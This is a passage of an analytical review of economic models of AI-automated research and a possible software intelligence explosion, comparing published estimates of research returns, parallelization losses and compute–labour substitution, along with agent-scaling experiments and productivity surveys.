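Published values of r do not all measure the same thing. Davidson and Houlden's definition includes a deduction for labour's share of research, so their 1.2 can be compared directly with a threshold of 1. Their median assumptions of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a λ/β of 2.4, which they halve to make the deduction. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 is λ/β before any such deduction. Ho and Whitfill are less optimistic than Davidson and Houlden about acceleration on fixed chips, although comparing 1.89 directly with 1.2 would make them look more optimistic.

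This reflects a disagreement about which experiments matter. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter when computing power for experiments stops growing. They argue that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies cannot run more of them than before because training runs have grown too. If they are right, past growth in computing power contributed less to software progress than ε = 0.67 implies.

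Historical trends cannot settle this, because both inputs rose steadily and together. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing the innovations they produce. They also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, although few organisations can afford the large runs.

### Separating efficiency from capability

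The equations so far treat better AI as a larger number of researchers. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His model separates efficiency, the research output from a unit of computing power on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own returns:

r_E = g_E / g_R

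r_C = g_C / [(1−σ) · g_R]

g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_C is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. The elasticity σ appears because a smaller human-only share loosens the limit on research more when tasks substitute easily for one another. Acceleration sustains itself only if both ratios exceed 1. Fast automation is not enough without efficiency gains, because AI then spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks, and the supply of research labour does not grow.

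r_E is the r of the earlier estimates, applied mainly to inference, and its central value is 1.07. Estimating r_C is harder because no public record shows which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours that goes into tasks below that length.

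He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimated k at 1.31 from METR's measurements of how long tasks take skilled people. Each doubling of the time horizon then divides the human-only share by 2^1.31, which automates about 60 percent of the remaining work.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of this to software and the rest to larger training runs. With σ at 0.61, the calculation is:

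g_C = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16

r_C = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

This estimate looks comfortably above 1, but the value of k is uncertain. Tadepalli fitted it to tasks longer than four hours, and METR had timed only 15 of those, none longer than 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. METR also chose tasks with a clear scope and automatic scoring, so the mix of task lengths partly reflects what was practical to test. Real research may contain far more long tasks.

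Anthropic reports, according to Chan and colleagues, that the share of its research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The remaining share fell from 99 to 74 percent, a rate of about 0.7 a year. Tadepalli's method implies about 2.5 a year before he separates software from computing power. Using 0.7 in the rest of his formula gives an r_C just under 1. The comparison is crude because it covers five months at one company and counts work that AI did rather than work it could have done. But it is a reason to be less confident that the capability condition holds than Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 would justify.

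In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo simulation, 56 percent of draws have r_E above 1, 85 percent have r_C above 1, and 49 percent have both. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Whether a draw accelerates depends most on the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether a draw accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. No draw from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerates, compared with 85 percent of draws from the fastest fifth.

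The simulation probably understates the uncertainty about efficiency. Its 95 percent range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02 a year, which excludes one of the four measurements it is based on, the scale-independent figure of 0.09. The model also omits experimental compute, so no draw includes the deduction for it that brought all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

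## What is lost when more researchers work in parallel

How quickly progress accelerates once AI does the research depends on the size of λ as well as on r. If research effort consisted only of researchers, multiplying their number by N would multiply the pace of progress by N^λ:

| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 times the pace | 2.5 | 1.6 |
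| 100 times | 25 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 16 | 4.0 |

The highest and lowest of these values of λ give results that differ by a factor of three with ten times as many researchers, and by a factor of about thirty with a thousand times as many.

### Why extra researchers add less

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. Research is different because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The more people search the same area, the more often they find what someone else has already found.

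Researchers can avoid some of this duplication by telling each other what they are doing, but that takes time. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Someone also has to divide the work and combine the results.

Even a perfectly coordinated team has to wait for results. Researchers often cannot design an experiment until they have seen the results of an earlier one, and a training run is a long series of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner.

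A field that expands quickly may also have to hire people who are less able or less experienced than its current researchers. Whether this lowers λ depends on how effort is measured. A headcount counts newcomers and veterans equally, so the drop in quality lowers the measured λ. Dividing research spending by a standard skilled wage, as Bloom and colleagues did, partly corrects for this, because newcomers on lower pay count for less.

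### Estimates from human research

Jones's 1995 growth model includes λ, but growth on its steady path depends only on the ratio of λ to β. To estimate λ separately, economists need research effort to vary independently of the existing stock of knowledge. They usually compare countries, regions or firms, and estimate how patents, or another measure of new ideas, vary with research staff or spending and with existing knowledge.

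Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined such studies in a meta-regression, which relates each study's estimate to how the study was done. The average exponent was only about 0.2. It was higher in studies that measured research by labour and in those that used instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in effort that have an outside cause. It was lower in studies that measured research resources by population. Sequeira and Neves also found some publication bias.

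This pattern suggests that 0.2 is too low for research labour. Population is a poor measure of research effort, and random error in the measure generally pulls the estimated exponent towards zero. Instrumental variables can correct for that error. Spending has a different problem. When a country raises its research budget quickly, part of the money may go to higher pay for scientists it already employs, so effort rises by less than spending.

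Comparisons between countries can also make λ look too high. Suppose that the world's discoveries barely increase with research effort, and that each country's share of patents matches its share of researchers. A small country that doubles its researchers will then nearly double its patents, mostly by getting to discoveries before other countries do. The estimated exponent will be close to 1, even though the exponent for the world is close to 0. The same problem affects Fort and colleagues' estimates of how firms' patents respond to their research spending, which are 0.26 and 0.48.

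The evidence from software projects is about single teams. Brooks's law, which the computer scientist Fred Brooks set out in 1975, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) credits Brooks with observing that communication overhead grows with the square of team size. Taken literally, the law implies a negative λ for a project near its deadline. But it applies to the months when newcomers still need training. A whole field has more time, and it can set up separate teams instead of enlarging one.

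Separate teams may be better for discovery. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of human groups in which large teams mostly developed existing ideas while small teams found new ones. Dense communication spread good solutions quickly but ended exploration early. These studies suggest that λ depends on how researchers are organised, but they are more useful for deciding how to organise researchers than for choosing a value of λ.

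### The values in takeoff models

Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the λ of 0.6 in Forethought's simulation. Halving it to allow for labour's share of research gives an exponent of 0.3 for labour alone, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. They link to the meta-regression when they introduce the effect, but its average of 0.2 would make the labour exponent 0.1, below their range.

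The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of about 0.5 for coding labour, so AI tools equivalent to having 1.8 times as many engineers speed up coding by only about 34 percent. METR's smaller model uses an exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for research labour. Chan and colleagues used a λ of 1.40, which is far above all of these.

These differences greatly affect how fast efficiency grows. If r is 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and software has no physical limits, then with Forethought's median labour exponent of 0.3, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about two and a half years. With an exponent of 0.6 this takes 15 months, and with 0.1 it takes more than seven years.

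A modeller also has to decide whether λ applies to thinking speed as well as to the number of researchers. Forethought defines full automation of AI research as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. If λ is 0.6 and applies to the full 900-fold rise in effort, progress becomes 59 times faster. But thinking faster gives a researcher no reason to duplicate more work, and if λ applies only to the 30 copies, progress becomes 231 times faster. Both figures are far too high as forecasts because experiments still take time and computing power. Forethought's median estimate of the initial speedup is a factor of 8.

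### Whether λ can stay constant

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to treating λ as a constant. Under a constant λ, however low, enough researchers can produce any pace of progress. At λ = 0.2, the equation implies that 10^15 times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster.

Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An AI company could not avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once either. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

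His alternative adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers whatever allows people or AI systems to divide research, coordinate it and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Software for running teams of AI agents is another. Effective research effort is then whichever is smaller, the raw effort R or the amount that parallelization technology can absorb, P:

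R_effective = min(R, P)

Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical data contain little information about P. He distinguishes three cases for what happens after automation:

- P improves at least as fast as research effort, and the standard models are right.
- P improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort, and an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
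- P improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, research effort doubles with each doubling of efficiency, but it needs to rise by only 78 percent to keep the growth rate constant. Suppose P has become the limit. If P also doubles, each doubling of efficiency still takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If P rises by 90 percent, each doubling takes about 4 percent less time. If P rises by 78 percent, growth is steady, and if it rises by less than that, growth slows. A fairly small shortfall in P is therefore enough to stop the acceleration when r is 1.2, as it is here. If r were 3, P would need to rise by only 26 percent to keep growth steady.

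It is hard to dispute that some ceiling exists, but its effect on takeoff depends on how high it is, which nobody has measured. If P is far above the effort that AI companies could supply in the first years after automation, the standard models would still work for those years. The strict minimum is also a simplification, since extra researchers probably become less useful gradually, which would correspond to a λ that falls as effort grows. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he claims that a historical r above 1 is not enough to establish this. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs.

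### Copies of one model

Estimates from human research may not apply to AI, because replacing people with copies of a model reduces some of the losses from working in parallel but not others. Average researcher quality no longer declines as more are added, since the thousandth copy is as capable as the first. Coordination should also become much easier, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. However, training runs take just as long when AI systems do the research.

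Duplication could get worse with AI, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says AI teams are much less varied today. A λ estimated from people could therefore be too high or too low for AI.

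### Experiments with growing numbers of agents

Researchers can now vary the number of AI agents directly. Wang and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours each on 12 automatically scored tasks, ranging from code for graphics chips to formal proofs. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 did.

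Statistics explains much of this flattening. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, whereas under a constant λ it would add more. But independent attempts are the least coordinated way to use many agents, so the flattening is a poor guide to what a well-run group could do.

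Agents that shared a forum did better, but on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. Agents tended to copy each other, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think copying helps small teams but makes large ones settle on a single approach.

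Results may have declined in the largest teams partly because the forum's index showed them only the newest and unread posts. There were also at most five runs at each team size above ten. Still, splitting the same 100 agents into ten teams improved the results, the kind of gain Trammell attributes to parallelization technology.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, found no such decline on work that divides more easily. Their agents had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch and chose their own subtasks. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19 percent with one agent to 29 percent with 128. On pandoc, a document converter, the share rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024.

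These scores do not give λ, because later tests may be harder to pass than early ones, so the small gains could reflect β as well. The time needed to reach a fixed score is more informative. In the law of motion, if effort is constant, the time to get from one level of A to another is proportional to R^(−λ), whatever β is. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the 30-minute check, while 8 agents first did so at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives:

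λ ≈ ln 3 / ln 16 ≈ 0.4

This is a very rough estimate. Checks came every half hour, so the true speedup could be as low as two, which would give a λ of 0.25, or well above three. The estimate also comes from one program, and the agents were copying the behaviour of existing software instead of looking for new ideas.

Results on research tasks are less encouraging. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel raised the best score on one optimisation problem by 21 percent but did not improve the training of nanochat, a small language model. The agents improved very little in the second half of their budget. On another task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their session histories finished 15 percent ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. At least some of the slowdown therefore came from agents getting stuck, and in a simple measurement, this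 could look like a shortage of ideas.

Running experiments in parallel can even make results worse. When *ResearchGym* (2026) let an agent launch several training runs at once, the agent spent its time fixing coordination failures and did worse than when it ran them in sequence. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that the best number of agents depended on the task, and recommended using no more experiment agents than the available computing power can keep busy.

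*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula in which the performance of research agents depends on the logarithm of their number multiplied by the logarithm of the time they have. *AIRA_2* chose this formula partly because it has diminishing returns, so it is not independent evidence of them. The paper also required performance to approach a perfect score as the number of agents grows. Under the formula, enough agents could therefore do almost any task in ten minutes, which Trammell considers impossible.

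Trammell proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and measure progress over a fixed period. They would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Then they would improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves, which would be evidence of how quickly P can grow. Trammell warns that the test has to distinguish losses due to parallel work from the rising difficulty of the problem. Recording how long each group takes to reach the same training speed would help, for the same reason as in the pandoc example.

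Much of the material for such a test already exists. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned 19 human records for fast NanoGPT training into tasks for AI agents and reports 6,840 agent runs, averaging about ten hours each. The improvements behind those records could also show how much of the work had to happen in sequence. If each one works without the others, people could have found them all at the same time, but if some help only in combination with earlier ones, more researchers would have saved less time. But the benchmark allowed each training run at most an hour, so a λ measured there would probably be too high for research where one experiment takes weeks.

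## Whether computing power limits research when labour is plentiful

How far research effort rises when AI makes labour plentiful but adds no chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The formula given earlier for combining labour L and experimental compute K weighted them equally. With a weight of γ on compute, it becomes:

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Many papers instead use ρ, which is negative when σ is below 1 and zero when σ = 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function that Ho and Whitfill used.

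Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and R is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. At σ = 1, R is the square root of 100, which is 10. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and R is (0.5 + 0.5·10)², or about 30. The differences widen as labour grows:

| σ | R with 100 times the labour | R with 1,000 times | R with unlimited labour |
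|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

If σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, any acceleration eventually stops. Efficiency gains add to the supply of AI labour, but progress speeds up only while a 1 percent rise in labour raises research effort by more than 1/r percent. That response is constant when σ is 1, but when σ is lower it shrinks towards zero as labour becomes more plentiful. With equal weights on labour and computing power and an r of 3, near the top of the published estimates, acceleration stops once labour has doubled if σ is 0.5, or risen 32-fold if σ is 0.83.

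### Estimates from factories

Economists have long estimated σ for capital and labour, and people debating AI have borrowed one of their figures. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated σ at about 0.7 for US manufacturing. They give a range of 0.5 to 0.7 in the version published in 2021.

Oberfield and Raval's method relies on lasting wage differences between parts of the United States. Machinery costs roughly the same everywhere, so a plant in a high-wage area has more reason to replace workers with machines. Using census data on more than 180,000 plants at a time, they found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within plants, meaning that plants used only about 3 to 5 percent more capital per worker where wages were 10 percent higher. High wages also shift sales towards plants that already use a lot of machinery, which accounts for about a third of the substitution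 in the sector as a whole.

Researchers at Epoch AI used the 0.7 estimate to argue that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A takeoff model applies them to ratios that vary by several powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not the effect of workers being smarter or thinking faster.

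Estimates of the elasticity over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Oberfield and Raval's theoretical analysis similarly puts the elasticity between their baseline and 1 if technology can adapt. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research within days or weeks, so the long-run value might apply almost at once. That is speculative, but the manufacturing figure clearly deserves little weight. AI researchers learn a lot from small models, but manufacturers can't learn how to build washing machines by building much smaller ones.

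### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that a company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants done. With w as the wage and p as the price of compute, this gives:

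ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

When compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, the company uses σ percent more of it per employee. The slope of compute per employee against relative prices is therefore an estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites.

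They estimated a baseline version using the raw quantity of compute, K. Because larger models may need larger experiments, they also estimated a version using E, the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. In this version, E = x·K/T, where T is training compute and x is how many times smaller than a full training run an experiment can be and still give a useful answer.

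The baseline gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of σ = 2.58, which means that one can easily replace the other. The frontier version gives −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, so the natural reading is zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Allowing for errors in the data, the 95 percent intervals are about 1.3 to 3.9 for the baseline and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier version.

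The two versions disagree because they interpret the falling share of wages in research spending in opposite ways. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and a shift of spending towards an input that is getting cheaper is a sign that it can easily replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies are buying experiments rather than raw compute, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests they could not do without it.

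A third possibility is that the technology changed. Companies discovered that larger models worked better, which would have led them to buy more compute at any given price. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof that records of output, inputs and prices over time cannot separate substitution from such a change. They used local wage differences to get round this problem. Whitfill and Wu control for permanent differences between companies but not for trends that all four share. They also used local wages to isolate changes in relative prices and got similar results (2.77 and 0.13), but local wages cannot account for a common shift towards larger models.

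The frontier estimate has a more basic weakness: Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, as part of K and as a control. The control absorbs the variation in K, so only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows little more than that headcount hardly changed with relative prices after controlling for training compute.

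Whitfill and Wu see one argument for the frontier version, which is that adding training compute as a control should not change the baseline's result if the baseline is right. But when research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, the control would change the result even if the baseline were right.

The baseline estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 (standard error about 0.65) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling on research effort, although a very high one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

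### What companies' spending reveals

A company's budget gives information about γ, the weight on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its costs adjusts its budget until the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research. Each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1 percent more of that input.

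Even if the company misjudges what it needs, the shares show what it believes each input contributes. They may understate the value of compute when chips are scarce, because a company that cannot buy as many as it wants would gain more from another chip than the chip costs. One year's shares are consistent with any value of σ, so estimating σ requires observing how the shares change when prices change.

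Cognitive labour has a much larger weight in the estimate for research in general than in the one for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technology as a whole, gives it a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 percent of US research spending. For AI research, Ho and Whitfill use 0.33, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget. With σ = 1, a 100-fold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 25 under the first weight and by less than 5 under the second.

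Even for a single company, the compute share depends on what counts as research compute. Ho and Whitfill started from $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute, a compute share of 59 percent. After including stock pay, excluding non-research staff and counting more kinds of research spending, they got about 75 percent. Their central value is the average of the two.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate a far higher total for OpenAI in the same year, about $5 billion on compute for research and development. They estimate that only 9.6 percent of this went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models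 that the companies never released.

Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. Combining that with the two figures for compute gives four possible compute shares for OpenAI in 2024:

| Compute counted as research | Salaries only ($0.7 billion) | Total pay ($1.75 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as first reported ($1 billion) | 59% | 36% |
| All R&D compute except final runs ($4.5 billion) | 87% | 72% |

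When σ is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 1.6 with the lowest γ in the table and 7.4 with the highest. The lower right cell is probably the most suitable for a model, since shares given to staff are a real cost and much of what companies call training is exploratory. It gives a threshold of 3.6, slightly above the 3 implied by Ho and Whitfill's central value. But it includes pay for staff who do no research, and excluding that pay would raise the threshold further.

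The Denain and Wu figures also cast doubt on the data behind the frontier estimate. They imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has published how it changed between 2014 and 2024.

### Is compute a hard limit?

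The argument for a hard limit is that machine learning researchers usually cannot tell whether an idea works until they try it, which takes compute. A large AI workforce could waste less compute, but once every experiment was well designed, adding more researchers would not help. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

This argument depends largely on how big the experiments must be. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also need the most compute to find and test. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they add that nobody knows whether they must.

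Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows along with research labour. If both double at the same rate, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold for acceleration returns to r = 1.

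This works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. Companies also use better algorithms to train more capable models, so training the most capable model still takes as much compute as before, and so does an experiment near its size. Whitfill and Wu point out that the efficiency gain therefore cancels out of their ratio K/T.

Over the past decade, according to Forethought, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic progress did not slow, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on such experiments. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, unless researchers made up for the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If they did, automated researchers might be able to do the same. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, this would be a rise in x, which they hold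 constant. If x rose tenfold, a company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, and research effort could rise even at σ = 0. Much of the disagreement about σ is really about how far x can rise.

AI researchers could also choose experiments better, stop failing ones early and make the code that runs them faster. Some improvements, such as better tools for models to use, need few large experiments. Forethought argues that a company needs only one productive route to progress that is not limited by compute, so a sceptic has to show that compute limits every route. A company would certainly shift its efforts towards research that uses less compute, much as high wages shift sales towards plants with more machinery. It is less clear whether that research would produce as much progress.

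Forethought bases its range for σ, 0.83 to 1, on how fast progress could become with unlimited superintelligent researchers on today's chips. It considers a maximum below 10 times the current pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights on compute and labour, a maximum of about 30 corresponds to σ = 0.83. This estimate relies on intuition about the maximum and also depends on the weights. With a compute weight of 0.67, σ = 0.83 gives a maximum of only about 7, and a maximum of 30 requires a σ of about 0.9.

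Forethought also says that values within its range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the differences, because with 1,000 times the labour, research effort is already three times as high at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83. Forethought is more cautious in its overall conclusion, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

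### The values that modellers adopted

The σ of 0.61 in *GATE* depends on several assumptions. A review of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the US economy gave a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends to ρ and took a value near the middle, −0.65. The exact midpoint is −0.69, and averaging the elasticities instead would have given a σ of 0.66. Epoch AI then applied the result to substitution between different labour tasks, although the review measured substitution between capital and labour. *GATE* also restricts ρ to negative values, so its users cannot choose a σ of 1 or more.

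| Source | σ | What substitutes for what | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | 0.61 | labour tasks across the economy | US estimates for capital and labour |
| Tadepalli | 0.61 | tasks within AI research | same value as *GATE* |
| Forethought's earlier 2025 report | 1 | AI researchers and compute | assumption |
| Forethought's later range | 0.83–1 | AI researchers and compute | judgement about maximum speed |
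| Ho and Whitfill | 1 | AI researchers and compute | assumption, with weights from OpenAI's budget |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 1 | cognitive labour and other research inputs | assumption, with weights from US research spending |

None of these values comes from measuring how well labour replaces compute in AI research. Tadepalli's 0.61 does not describe that trade-off, because his model omits experimental compute. A modeller who uses it to represent a shortage of compute is indirectly relying on an estimate about capital in the whole economy.

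Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would vary only compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies also vary labour at random or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each. Running the labour experiment with AI agents instead of human researchers would cut the cost and let a company vary labour 100-fold or more on the same chips, a range that no data on human staff can cover.

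## Surveys that ask researchers how much AI speeds up their work

Asking staff to estimate their speedup from AI costs much less than varying their computing budgets, and an AI company can ask about models it has not released. Randomized trials have also become harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated its 2025 trial, developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. Takeoff modellers therefore take many of their values for researcher uplift from self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, used the gains that Anthropic's engineers reported.

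### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. About 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, though the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR acknowledges that people with unusual views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

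One question was about speed, meaning how much longer the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value:

- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

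The median speed gain was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times as a forecast for March 2027.

Answers to the value questions can be partly checked against one another. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to do what they did in one month with it would have produced half as much value in one month without it. Answers to the first and third questions should therefore match, but they differed noticeably. Answers to the second should be higher than answers to the first because of the losses from parallel work. With λ at 0.6, it takes about 3.2 people to match one person working twice as fast. METR saw no clear gap between the two. Respondents may have had a general impression of how much AI helps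 and given roughly that number for every question.

METR considers the answers broadly consistent, because the value measures were moderately correlated and it removed only 10 of 359 respondents for poor data. That cut-off was lenient, since about two thirds of respondents gave at least one anomalous answer. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit.

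Consistent answers can still be wrong. Respondents recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, which is close to what developers in METR's randomized trial believed at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could check public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It concluded in only one of the seven cases that AI agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work.

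METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the trial, but they may instead have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

### Why speed exceeds value

People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks cheaper. METR (2026) illustrates the effect with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, and the engineer keeps the same division of time. Output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day to 4 of each. There are three ways to measure the gain:

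- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 1.7 times.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 3 times.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents multiplied by code changes, value rises 2.2 times.

The gain in value lies between the other two as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because the rise in prices they find depends on whether they use the old shopping basket or the new one.

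The gap can become very large when AI eliminates almost all the work in a task. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, even if the website adds almost nothing to the research. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI lets them do it with little effort.

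Takeoff models need the gain in value, because R represents what research effort achieves. METR's estimate of 1.4 to 2 for value is therefore a better input than its estimate of 3 for speed. Even the value estimate may be too high, since METR suspects that people commonly think about speed when they answer questions about productivity. The gap between the two measures was smaller than METR expected.

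### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported gain |
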